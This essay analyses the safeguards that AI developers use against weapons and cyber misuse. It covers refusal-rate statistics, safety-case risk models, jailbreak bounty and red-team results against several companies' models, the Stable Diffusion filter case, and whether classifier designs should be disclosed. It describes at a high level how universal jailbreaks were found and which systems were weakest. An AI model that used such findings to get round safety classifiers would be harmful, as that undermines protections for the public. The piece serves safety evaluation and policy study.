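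| Anthropic system | Prohibited content | What the rate counts | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the first bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved version | CBRN | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved version | Chemical only | Conversations refused beyond those the model refused anyway | 0.38% | 3,800 |
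| Older design, rebuilt for the 2026 comparison | CBRN | Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 730 |
| Final two-stage system | CBRN | Queries it would have refused in a month | 0.05% | 500 |

The refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of conversations and the second a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If conversations averaged ten queries and the flags fell at random, 0.05% of queries would mean about 0.5% of conversations, which is more than 0.38%. The flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share would be lower than 0.5%, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

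The 0.38% is also imprecise. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the margin of error runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The two systems also blocked different content. The newer one covered all CBRN weapons, which should have made a low refusal rate harder to achieve. A fairer comparison is between the 0.073% for the rebuilt older design and the 0.05%, a drop of about a third. The real advance in 2026 was a single system with both a low refusal rate and a fairly strong result against human attackers.

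None of these figures is exactly a false positive rate. A refusal rate includes dangerous requests that the classifier correctly blocked, though these are probably a small share of ordinary traffic. It also includes harmless requests in the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose.

The average also hides which users are blocked most. The version with the 0.38% figure blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless conversations about chemistry. It blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from standard exams, but 26% of very difficult graduate-level ones. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. Developers should publish separate rates for the fields their classifiers cover, because a model could have a tiny overall rate and still be nearly useless to chemists.

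### From measured effort to estimated risk

Neither a robustness score nor a refusal rate tells a developer whether a system is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, sets out how to assemble the evidence for that decision. UK AISI summarises it in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
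2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some, such as fixing newly found jailbreaks, keep the others working.
3. Document evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
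4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

The five steps would expose some obvious gaps, such as a developer having no plan to retest its classifiers. But they don't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow all five and still release a system on evidence that most outsiders would find inadequate. UK AISI later acknowledged this problem by asking what thresholds a developer could set for a given level of risk.

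Anthropic's researchers had already tried to roughly connect test scores to risk. They imagined a weapons project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and assumed that a novice using an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each one. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed that the protected model gives full detail 60% of the time and half detail the rest of the time, which lowers the average chance per step to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%. But this assumes that the novice can't recover from a bad answer. If asking again raised the chance per step to 90%, the overall chance would be 0.5%, and the safeguards would have reduced it by a factor of only 15 instead of tens of thousands. The researchers call the calculation illustrative and mention this weakness.

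*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025), from UK AISI, Redwood Research and others, is a more complete attempt. It presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. The term comes from industries such as defence, and a British military standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's argument has to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a chosen threshold.

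The attacker in this case is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of dangerous requests, and testers try to get them answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. It doesn't ban testers' accounts, but it adds to their time whenever a ban would have delayed them. It then combines the curves and extrapolates. A clean result is hard to extrapolate from because, when hardly any testers got an answer, the developer has to guess what would have happened if testing had continued.

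The next step is to work out how much the safeguards slow a novice down. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model gets Q requests answered per day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes an extra E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Many novices will have given up by then. The model estimates the yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage from a successful one, and the average chance of success given how long people keep trying. Subtracting the harm expected without an AI assistant gives the harm that the protected assistant adds.

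As an invented example, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and those who work for 50 days with an unprotected model have a 10% chance of success. If 30% of them persist that long, there are 0.6 successes a year. Now suppose the safeguards add 100 days of work and only 5% persist for the full 150 days. That leaves 0.1 successes a year. If 0.05 successes a year would occur without any AI, the safeguards have cut the added risk from 0.55 successes a year to 0.05.

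But if 15% of novices persist for 150 days instead of 5%, the added risk is 0.25 a year, five times as high. The red team measures the 100 days of delay, while the share of people who persist comes from expert judgement. Expert judgement is also the listed evidence for several other parts of the argument, including whether the test requests are representative and whether the model's assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally better than no model. That seems right, mainly because critics can see which guesses affect the result most and replace them with their own.

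### The novice who doesn't have to search

The argument is weakest where it uses testers' search time to estimate how long a novice would need. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more skilled on average than individual novices, and well paid for success. That would be enough if every novice had to find a jailbreak alone, but a novice can use one that somebody else has found. If a single expert shares a universal jailbreak, most of the 100 days of delay in the invented example disappear, and the risk returns to nearly what it would be with no safeguards. Comparing the average tester with the average novice doesn't address this, because the risk depends on how soon the best attacker succeeds and whether that person shares the method.

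Clymer and colleagues respond by having the developer keep testing after release. Its red team searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example numbers they use, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still have to carry out long projects.

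The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts only when the developer notices the danger, so the argument allows about two months for noticing it. The developer would probably notice a jailbreak posted on social media within days, but a small group could use one privately for much longer. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts, which is doubtful if news of it spreads among people who had given up.

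How much this matters depends on the type of harm. A biological weapon may take a novice months to make, which leaves time to respond. Clymer and colleagues say that their approach doesn't yet work for harms that take only a few days, and is difficult to apply where a few answers are enough to do serious damage. For slower harms, the safety case must include how long the developer takes to notice a jailbreak it hasn't been told about, which ordinary red-teaming doesn't measure. The developer could measure this by letting a trusted tester use a working jailbreak on the live system without warning the monitoring team, and timing how long the team takes to catch it.

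## What external tests have found since 2025

Since 2025, outsiders have found universal jailbreaks in most of the classifier systems with published test results. The main exceptions are Anthropic's 2025 prototype, its two-stage system of January 2026, and Claude Fable 5 before its launch. How meaningful those exceptions are depends on who attacked the systems, what the attackers could see, and how many harmless requests the classifiers were blocking at the time.

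### Anthropic's prototype and its public demo

The results of Anthropic's first two tests with human attackers seem to contradict each other. In the bounty program for its prototype classifiers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic counted participants as active only if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak.

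In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of the same model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. About 13,960 people tried it. Anthropic's headline figures of about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats cover only the 339 participants who got past at least one question. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed substantial changes from question to question. It had promised $30,000 in prizes and paid the four a total of $55,000.

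These opposite outcomes could be luck. The researchers' fuller estimate for the bounty is 4,720 hours, so the demo accounts for 44% of the combined time. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would have had a 44% chance of turning up in the demo rather than the bounty. The four people who passed every question are stronger evidence that the demo was easier, since all four would have come from the demo by chance only about 4% of the time. But that comparison is inexact, because two of the four had nothing close to a universal jailbreak, and the bounty's headline result counted only single jailbreaks that answered every question.

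If the demo was easier, the classifiers are the most likely reason. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while the demo's system appears to have been closer to the later, chemical-only version, which refused far less.

The groups of testers also differed. Anthropic invited the bounty participants, who were probably more skilled on average, but the demo reached far more people. If one person in 2,000 could break either system within a week, a group of 183 drawn at random would have a 91% chance of including no such person, while a group of 13,960 would include about seven.

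Demo participants also got feedback from an automatic grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so weaknesses found early were still there later. The grader made some mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. The prize money may also have mattered, since Anthropic announced it on the third day and the first complete passes came on the sixth.

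### Four classifier systems, up to January 2026

Anthropic then ran bounties on four more systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that four attacks on the older design got all eight target questions answered at half detail. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved the same result and took 100 hours to find. No attack achieved it against the next system, which had two stages but no probe, or against the final system, which had the probe and which testers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours.

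The final system looks stronger than the older design, but the bounties don't show that it is stronger than the two systems in between. Testers of the two-stage system without the probe found five serious breaches in 569,000 queries. At that rate, the 198,000 queries against the final system would have produced about 1.7 breaches, and testers found one. Even if the probe added nothing, they would find one or none nearly half the time.

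Cunningham and colleagues also note that the only breach of the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest breach of any other system. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the quickest of thirteen breaches will usually be faster than the only breach in a smaller test. The five breaches of the previous system took an average of 33 hours to find, so 30 hours is about typical.

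The clean result of January 2026 also calls for caution because the bounty on the previous system came up clean too, with nearly three times as many queries, before outside experts broke it. UK AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI all attacked various versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but the paper's published breach rates come from the bounties. Readers would need to see how those same experts did against the final system to know whether the probe closed the gap.

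### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic's claims for Fable 5 are broader and less detailed. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking its models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Because the hours are given as one total for all testers, readers can't tell how long UK AISI had, how far it got, or whether it would have found something with another week. Puresource News gives a second-hand figure of more than 1,000 hours for a bug bounty on Fable 5's classifiers, which also found no universal jailbreak.

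Anthropic (2026) concluded in the system card that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Amazon reported a way past them soon after launch.

Fable 5's clean result, like the prototype's, came from classifiers that blocked broadly. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and that it would make the classifiers more precise afterwards. At launch they blocked almost all biology questions, so the clean result is weak evidence about the more permissive biology classifier of August 2026.

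The system card includes results from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran on both versions of the model. Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers recognised the test tasks and handed them to the older model. This shows that the classifiers catch undisguised cybersecurity work, which is a precondition for resisting jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure that resistance.

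Anthropic also conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of using the model's biological abilities without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Classifier tests don't measure that risk, because a thief can run the stolen model without the classifier.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

When UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

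OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms press reports that UK AISI also broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. UK AISI attacked them in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive hacking, and some of the jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI told the company it expected further testing to find similar ones.

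While testing, UK AISI could see the exact policy that the safeguards enforce, the reasoning of the AI model that judges flagged conversations, and the classifiers' labels. Real attackers can't see any of this, so they may be unable to develop some of these jailbreaks.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They had similar access to the classifiers' labels and the judging model's reasoning, and focused on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were, so its report doesn't help outsiders judge how strong the safeguards were when testing began. OpenAI's bounties on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 have the same problem, since the non-disclosure agreement leaves it to the company to announce what testers found.

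OpenAI published unusually clear figures for an attack it ran itself. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs.

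The first pair of numbers matters beyond OpenAI because this jailbreak, unlike those tested on Claude Opus 4, barely reduced the model's ability. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbroken model's wrong answers to hold attackers back. The final 0% offers limited reassurance because it applies to a single attack that OpenAI had already studied and defended against, and UK AISI's staff were finding new ones in hours.

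OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that cybersecurity is the weaker area. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, though the sets differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. The system card doesn't mention UK AISI breaking the biological safeguards. UK AISI may have tried and failed, or it may have spent its time on cybersecurity.

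### FAR.AI's comparison of released models

The tests above each measured one company's safeguards, using different questions and pass marks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared four companies' models under nearly the same conditions. The researchers used the paid access available to any customer. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

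The requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. To save money, FAR.AI first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on another 24, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

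| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

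More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Testing found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models or for their previous releases, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The $14,000 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker with the same tools would need to spend, not the amount FAR.AI spent on each model. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of about one in 333. The random search succeeded about once in 16 attacks on Grok and once in 56 on Gemini. Measured in attacks, the two stronger models are therefore at least 20 times as hard to break as Grok and at least six times as hard as Gemini. In dollars, the gap between Grok and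 the stronger models is more than 240-fold, so much of it must come from how FAR.AI converts attacks into money, presumably including the price of running each one. FAR.AI found that other ways of estimating cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

The announcement also overstates the result for Grok. It gives $58 as the price of an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. In the full report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and even the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten on Grok 4.3. xAI therefore seems to have improved its defenses in biology between the two versions, while those in the other four domains stayed about as weak or got worse. Jailbreaks were cheapest in cybersecurity, at $24.

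Grading errors probably make the two weaker models look slightly better than they are. When FAR.AI compared its automatic graders with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and narrowly fail to count. The high totals for Grok suggest that the misses aren't spread evenly, but the true numbers are still more likely to be above the reported ones than below them.

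A larger limitation is that FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct. It argues that checking wouldn't change the ranking because the gap between the models is so large, and it cites recent research in which jailbroken frontier models kept their abilities. OpenAI's CyberGym figures are consistent with that research. Still, a detailed answer from Grok about explosives may be wrong, and the count of 385 jailbreaks doesn't measure how many would help a bomb-maker.

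The leaderboard also doesn't measure whether models answer harmless questions. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This matters most for Fable 5 in biology, because FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. Showing each model's false positive rate beside its jailbreak count would make the leaderboard much more useful to buyers and harder for developers to game.

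### The minimum standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that nobody can reliably get operational help with weapons or cyberattacks by using a known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks. FAR.AI set the standard low on purpose. It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known type that other companies already defend against in their products, so a company that fails can't claim the problem is unsolved.

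FAR.AI's test is best at exposing weak safeguards. Passing it proves much less, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Running those attacks against every model would have cost too much, but FAR.AI acknowledges that they can work especially well on the most robust systems.

FAR.AI has prior ties to companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for developers before release. Anthropic has thanked it for attacking earlier versions of its classifiers. I see no sign of favouritism in the numbers, but a company that FAR.AI has tested before may have repaired the weaknesses its testers tend to look for. FAR.AI also showed the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and fix faults.

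### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing. A few days after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. The table lists these two tests with the others. The figures come from the developers, except for FAR.AI's results and UK AISI's results on GPT-5.5.

| System | Testers | Access | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
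|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype, published February 2025 | 183 active bounty participants | Queries, with feedback on answers | Over 3,000 hours | One jailbreak that answers all ten questions | None |
| Anthropic's demo, February 2025 | The public, 339 counted | Chat with an automatic grader | About 3,700 hours | One jailbreak that answers all eight questions | One |
| Anthropic's older design, rebuilt | Bounty participants | API | 695,000 queries | All eight answers at half detail | Four |
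| Anthropic's exchange classifier | Bounty participants | API | 226,000 queries | All eight answers at half detail | One |
| Anthropic's two-stage system without the probe | Bounty participants | API, with sample questions | 569,000 queries | All eight answers at half detail | None, but outside experts later found some |
| Anthropic's final system, January 2026 | Bounty participants | API, with sample questions | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | All eight answers at half detail | None |
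| Claude Fable 5, before launch | US government, UK AISI, private organisations | Early access | Thousands of hours in total | A universal jailbreak | None |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | UK AISI | Safeguards meant for public use | Six hours for the jailbreak | A universal jailbreak | Found |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Four private organisations | Live classifier labels, judging model's reasoning | Over a month | Prohibited answers on several examples | Findings repaired, no count given |
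| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | UK AISI | The same, plus the exact policy wording | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | A universal jailbreak | Found in every round |
| Four companies' released models, June and July 2026 | FAR.AI | Ordinary API | 1,500 fixed attacks per model | At least 75% of requests in one domain | None on two models, hundreds on the other two |

The two results on GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and sent the same ones to every model, whereas UK AISI's researchers could see which classifier had caught a failed attempt and change the next one. Before FAR.AI began, OpenAI had also worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. The tasks differed too. FAR.AI scored written answers to single requests, with at most a scripted follow-up, while UK AISI also had the model carry out long hacking tasks.

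UK AISI's result is better evidence of what a skilled, patient attacker might eventually manage, and FAR.AI's of what someone could do today with borrowed techniques. Attackers who borrow techniques are far more common, but the $14,000 bound isn't reassuring about skilled ones. UK AISI needed six hours of an expert's time for GPT-5.5, which would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. An expert without UK AISI's access would probably need longer, though nobody has published a figure for how much longer.

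Hours of human testing may also become a poor measure of a classifier's strength. In February 2026, UK AISI researchers reported an automated attack that evaded classifiers which had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

### Differences between developers

More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In his talk on UK AISI's work, Davies reported that models' scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. He credited improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. FAR.AI's comparison is consistent with this. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic had been running its classifiers in products since May 2025 and OpenAI had been running its layered defences since July 2025, so both companies had a year or more to find and repair faults.

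Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for Google's result, because its researchers have published detailed work on probes for Gemini, including the finding that the probes did little against attackers who adapt. FAR.AI's attacks got through without adapting. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok from the outside, so it couldn't tell whether their classifiers missed the attacks, covered other subjects or weren't running at all. It didn't test any of Meta's models, so its ranking doesn't show how Meta compares with the others.

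These differences matter to everyone because an attacker can choose which model to use. FAR.AI warns that someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, and for a task that both models can do, Anthropic's stronger classifiers then protect nobody. The classifiers still matter for tasks that only the more capable model can do, since an attacker who switches to a weaker model gets weaker help. The number of dangerous tasks in that group depends on the models' abilities and can't be determined by counting jailbreaks.

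## Whether to publish how a classifier works

FAR.AI's attacks showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 have weak safeguards, but not why they are weak. Google and xAI could explain the reason in a page of documentation. Developers worry that attackers would read the page too, and how much it would help them depends on which part of the design it describes.

### What there is to publish

A developer can publish some parts of a classifier's design and withhold others.

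| Part | What users gain | What researchers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of prohibited uses | They can tell a mistaken block from an intended one | A standard to test against | Little, apart from learning which subjects the classifier doesn't cover |
| Written rules used for training | Reasons for borderline blocks | They can spot rules that are too broad or leave gaps | The exact border between permitted and prohibited requests |
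| Architecture | Almost nothing directly | They can look for faults between the stages | Knowledge of which stage to defeat first |
| Error rates | A way to choose between products | A check on their own measurements | The subject or language with the weakest detection |
| Thresholds | Little | With scores, the full trade-off between missed attacks and false positives | Little without scores, a precise target with them |
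| Training data | Almost nothing directly | Causes of bias and gaps | Subjects that the data covers thinly |
| Weights | They can run the classifier themselves | Unlimited testing | A private copy to practise on |

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules, which it calls a constitution and which are more detailed than a list of prohibited uses. As a sample of these rules, Anthropic says that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the chemical weapons treaty. The company has also published the architecture, overall refusal rate and compute use of its two-stage system, but its announcement leaves out the thresholds and weights.

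A classifier's threshold means little to anyone who can't see the scores, even though it sounds like the most sensitive item to publish. Customers of a commercial API usually see only whether a request went through, so if Anthropic announced that it blocks everything above 0.6, neither a biologist nor an attacker could do much with the information. An attacker who had the weights could compute scores, but could then estimate the threshold from a few requests to the live system without being told it. The biologist would like to know how many harmless biology questions the classifier blocks at its current threshold.

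Deciding whether to publish error rates is harder because the two kinds carry different risks. A developer that publishes false positive rates for each field helps legitimate users and tells attackers little. Publishing detection rates for each field is riskier because an attacker can use them to choose where to start. A developer could reasonably publish false positive rates in detail and give detection rates only to testers.

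### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion

An early case shows what can go wrong when a developer hides the simplest part of a design. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator with a filter meant to block explicit images. The filter's code was public but undocumented, and the developers hid the list of things it blocked. The code stored each of 17 "sensitive concepts" only as a string of numbers. The filter compared every generated image with these and blacked out any that came too close to one of them.

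Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. The hidden entries were ordinary words and phrases, which made them easy to guess. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. Three further concepts, all describing children, made the filter stricter when an image resembled them. Nothing on the list covered violence or gore, and the filter let such images through.

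Hiding the list did little to stop misuse. The researchers could reliably get sexual images past the filter with a technique that did not require knowing the list. The secrecy instead hurt developers building applications on Stable Diffusion, who had no easy way to learn that they needed a second filter for violence.

The researchers also found odd false positives. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. They could trace the error to a false association between Trump and one of the blocked concepts only because they could run the filter themselves.

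The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the concepts to spare users from reading explicit words. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid reason but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. A warning above the list would have spared users just as well. After publication, the researchers learned that a plain version of the list had been in a public code repository that the filter's documentation didn't link to. Even that version was confusing, because it listed five special concepts, while the filter used only three.

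This filter was much cruder than today's classifiers, so we can't infer much about them from how easily it was broken. The harm to application developers could also occur with better filters, because it didn't depend on how good this one was.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Rando and colleagues based their criticism on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. Armies were carrying ciphers into the field, where the enemy was bound to capture some of them. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers now use a more exact version, which is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

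The principle works for ciphers because the key is short, random and easy to replace. If the key has 128 bits, someone who knows the whole design still faces 2^128 possible keys. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it at once, and the old key won't decrypt new messages.

A safety classifier has no such key. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, which the developer can't replace instantly. Somebody who has the weights can run the classifier on any text and keep searching until they find harmful text that passes. Such text almost certainly exists, because every classifier makes mistakes.

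Retraining a classifier is somewhat like changing a cryptographic key, because it moves the boundary between what passes and what doesn't, so some old attacks stop working. But a new classifier trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes as the old one. For example, Anthropic's separate classifiers agreed with each other more than with its probe.

Varying the threshold also helps a little. Suppose a developer picks a threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6 for each conversation. An attack that scores 0.5 on the attacker's copy now fails about half the time, but the best jailbreaks, which might score 0.1, always get through. A harmless question that scores 0.5 will also be answered in some conversations and refused in others.

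Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, identify another difference between openness in computer security and openness in AI. Publishing the measure that decides an outcome may make an AI system less useful, because people can then satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. The researchers know of no good parallel in security. A classifier's written rules have this problem, since an attacker who knows exactly what counts as college homework can word a request to match.

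None of this refutes Kerckhoffs, who warned designers not to depend on secrecy but whose principle doesn't require anybody to publish anything. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, and they say that openness doesn't require disclosing every detail. They object to secrecy as the main protection.

A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing a classifier's design, by testing the classifier as if attackers knew how it worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs and tests defences this way so that the results reflect the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. Developers can do this by giving the design to vetted testers. If the classifier holds up, secrecy adds further protection. If it fails, the developer learns that the classifier's security depended on a secret that former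 employees, contractors and testers all know.

### What secrecy buys

The main argument for secrecy is that it slows attackers down. An attacker who doesn't know the design has to use attempts to find out which subjects the classifier covers and whether it reads the prompt, the answer or both. Those attempts cost money. Unless the attacker has a private copy to practise on, each one also passes through the developer's own systems, where monitoring may catch it.

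Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt, independently of the others, and that an attacker needs 500 failed attempts to find a jailbreak. The attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.99^500, or under 1%. With a good private copy of the classifier, the attacker might need only 20 failed attempts on the live system, which raises that chance to 82%. An attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts would do better than the first figure suggests, because the developer may notice a few of them without connecting them. Even so, the private copy removes most of the developer's opportunities to notice the attack.

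The risk that attackers could practise on a published classifier is a strong argument for withholding its weights if it guards a very capable model. The argument is weaker for training data, which might let an attacker build a rough copy, and weaker still for a description of the architecture. It hardly applies to a list of prohibited uses, which attackers can't use to test their attacks.

Secrecy can also protect the developer instead of the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is about models that companies use only internally, but its discussion of safeguards applies more generally. Disclosing the classifiers and how the developer stress-tests them would give outsiders assurance but might also expose weaknesses. The paper adds that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that make their safeguards look inadequate. Outsiders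 can't tell whether a company is withholding results for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

### How much the design helps an attacker

The published evidence on this question is indirect. In the Stable Diffusion case, it was possible to get past the filter without knowing the hidden list. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports working approximations of the filters on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, built without inside access. Given one malicious and one harmless input, the copies ranked the malicious one as more suspicious between 86% and 97% of the time, depending on the system and the test set. That measures how well the copies detect attacks, which isn't quite the same as how often they agree with the originals, and an attacker practising on a copy needs it to make the original's mistakes. Still, attackers may have something to practise on even when the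 weights are withheld.

*SoK* (2025) compared closed models with models whose weights are public by testing both with the same attacks, none of which used inside knowledge. The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on the closed models and 36.8% on the open ones, but the open models had also answered more of the harmful requests without any attack. When the researchers counted only the harmful answers that an attack had newly produced, the rates were almost equal, at 20.4% and 21.2%. Being closed therefore did little by itself to protect a model against outside attacks. However, the study tested models, not classifiers, and these figures don't show how much an attacker would gain from inside knowledge.

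UK AISI succeeded against GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, which suggests that inside information helps attackers. But UK AISI's researchers also adapted their attacks as they went, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from seeing the policy and the classifiers' labels.

A developer could measure how much knowing a classifier's design helps attackers by giving the design documents to a randomly chosen half of the participants in a bounty and comparing the two groups. Bounties produce few universal jailbreaks, so the comparison would have to use partial successes, such as the number of target questions each group got answered. Until somebody runs this experiment, claims that publishing an architecture is dangerous or harmless are mostly guesses.

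Publishing a classifier's architecture seems more likely to be harmless than harmful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded from experience in computer security that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. It also argued that a company loses few trade secrets by publishing what its competitors already know. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are all publicly known to use a first stage that needs little compute, followed by a stronger second one, so attackers can already read about this design. The report is more cautious about specific vulnerabilities, and recommends warning those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

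### What openness buys

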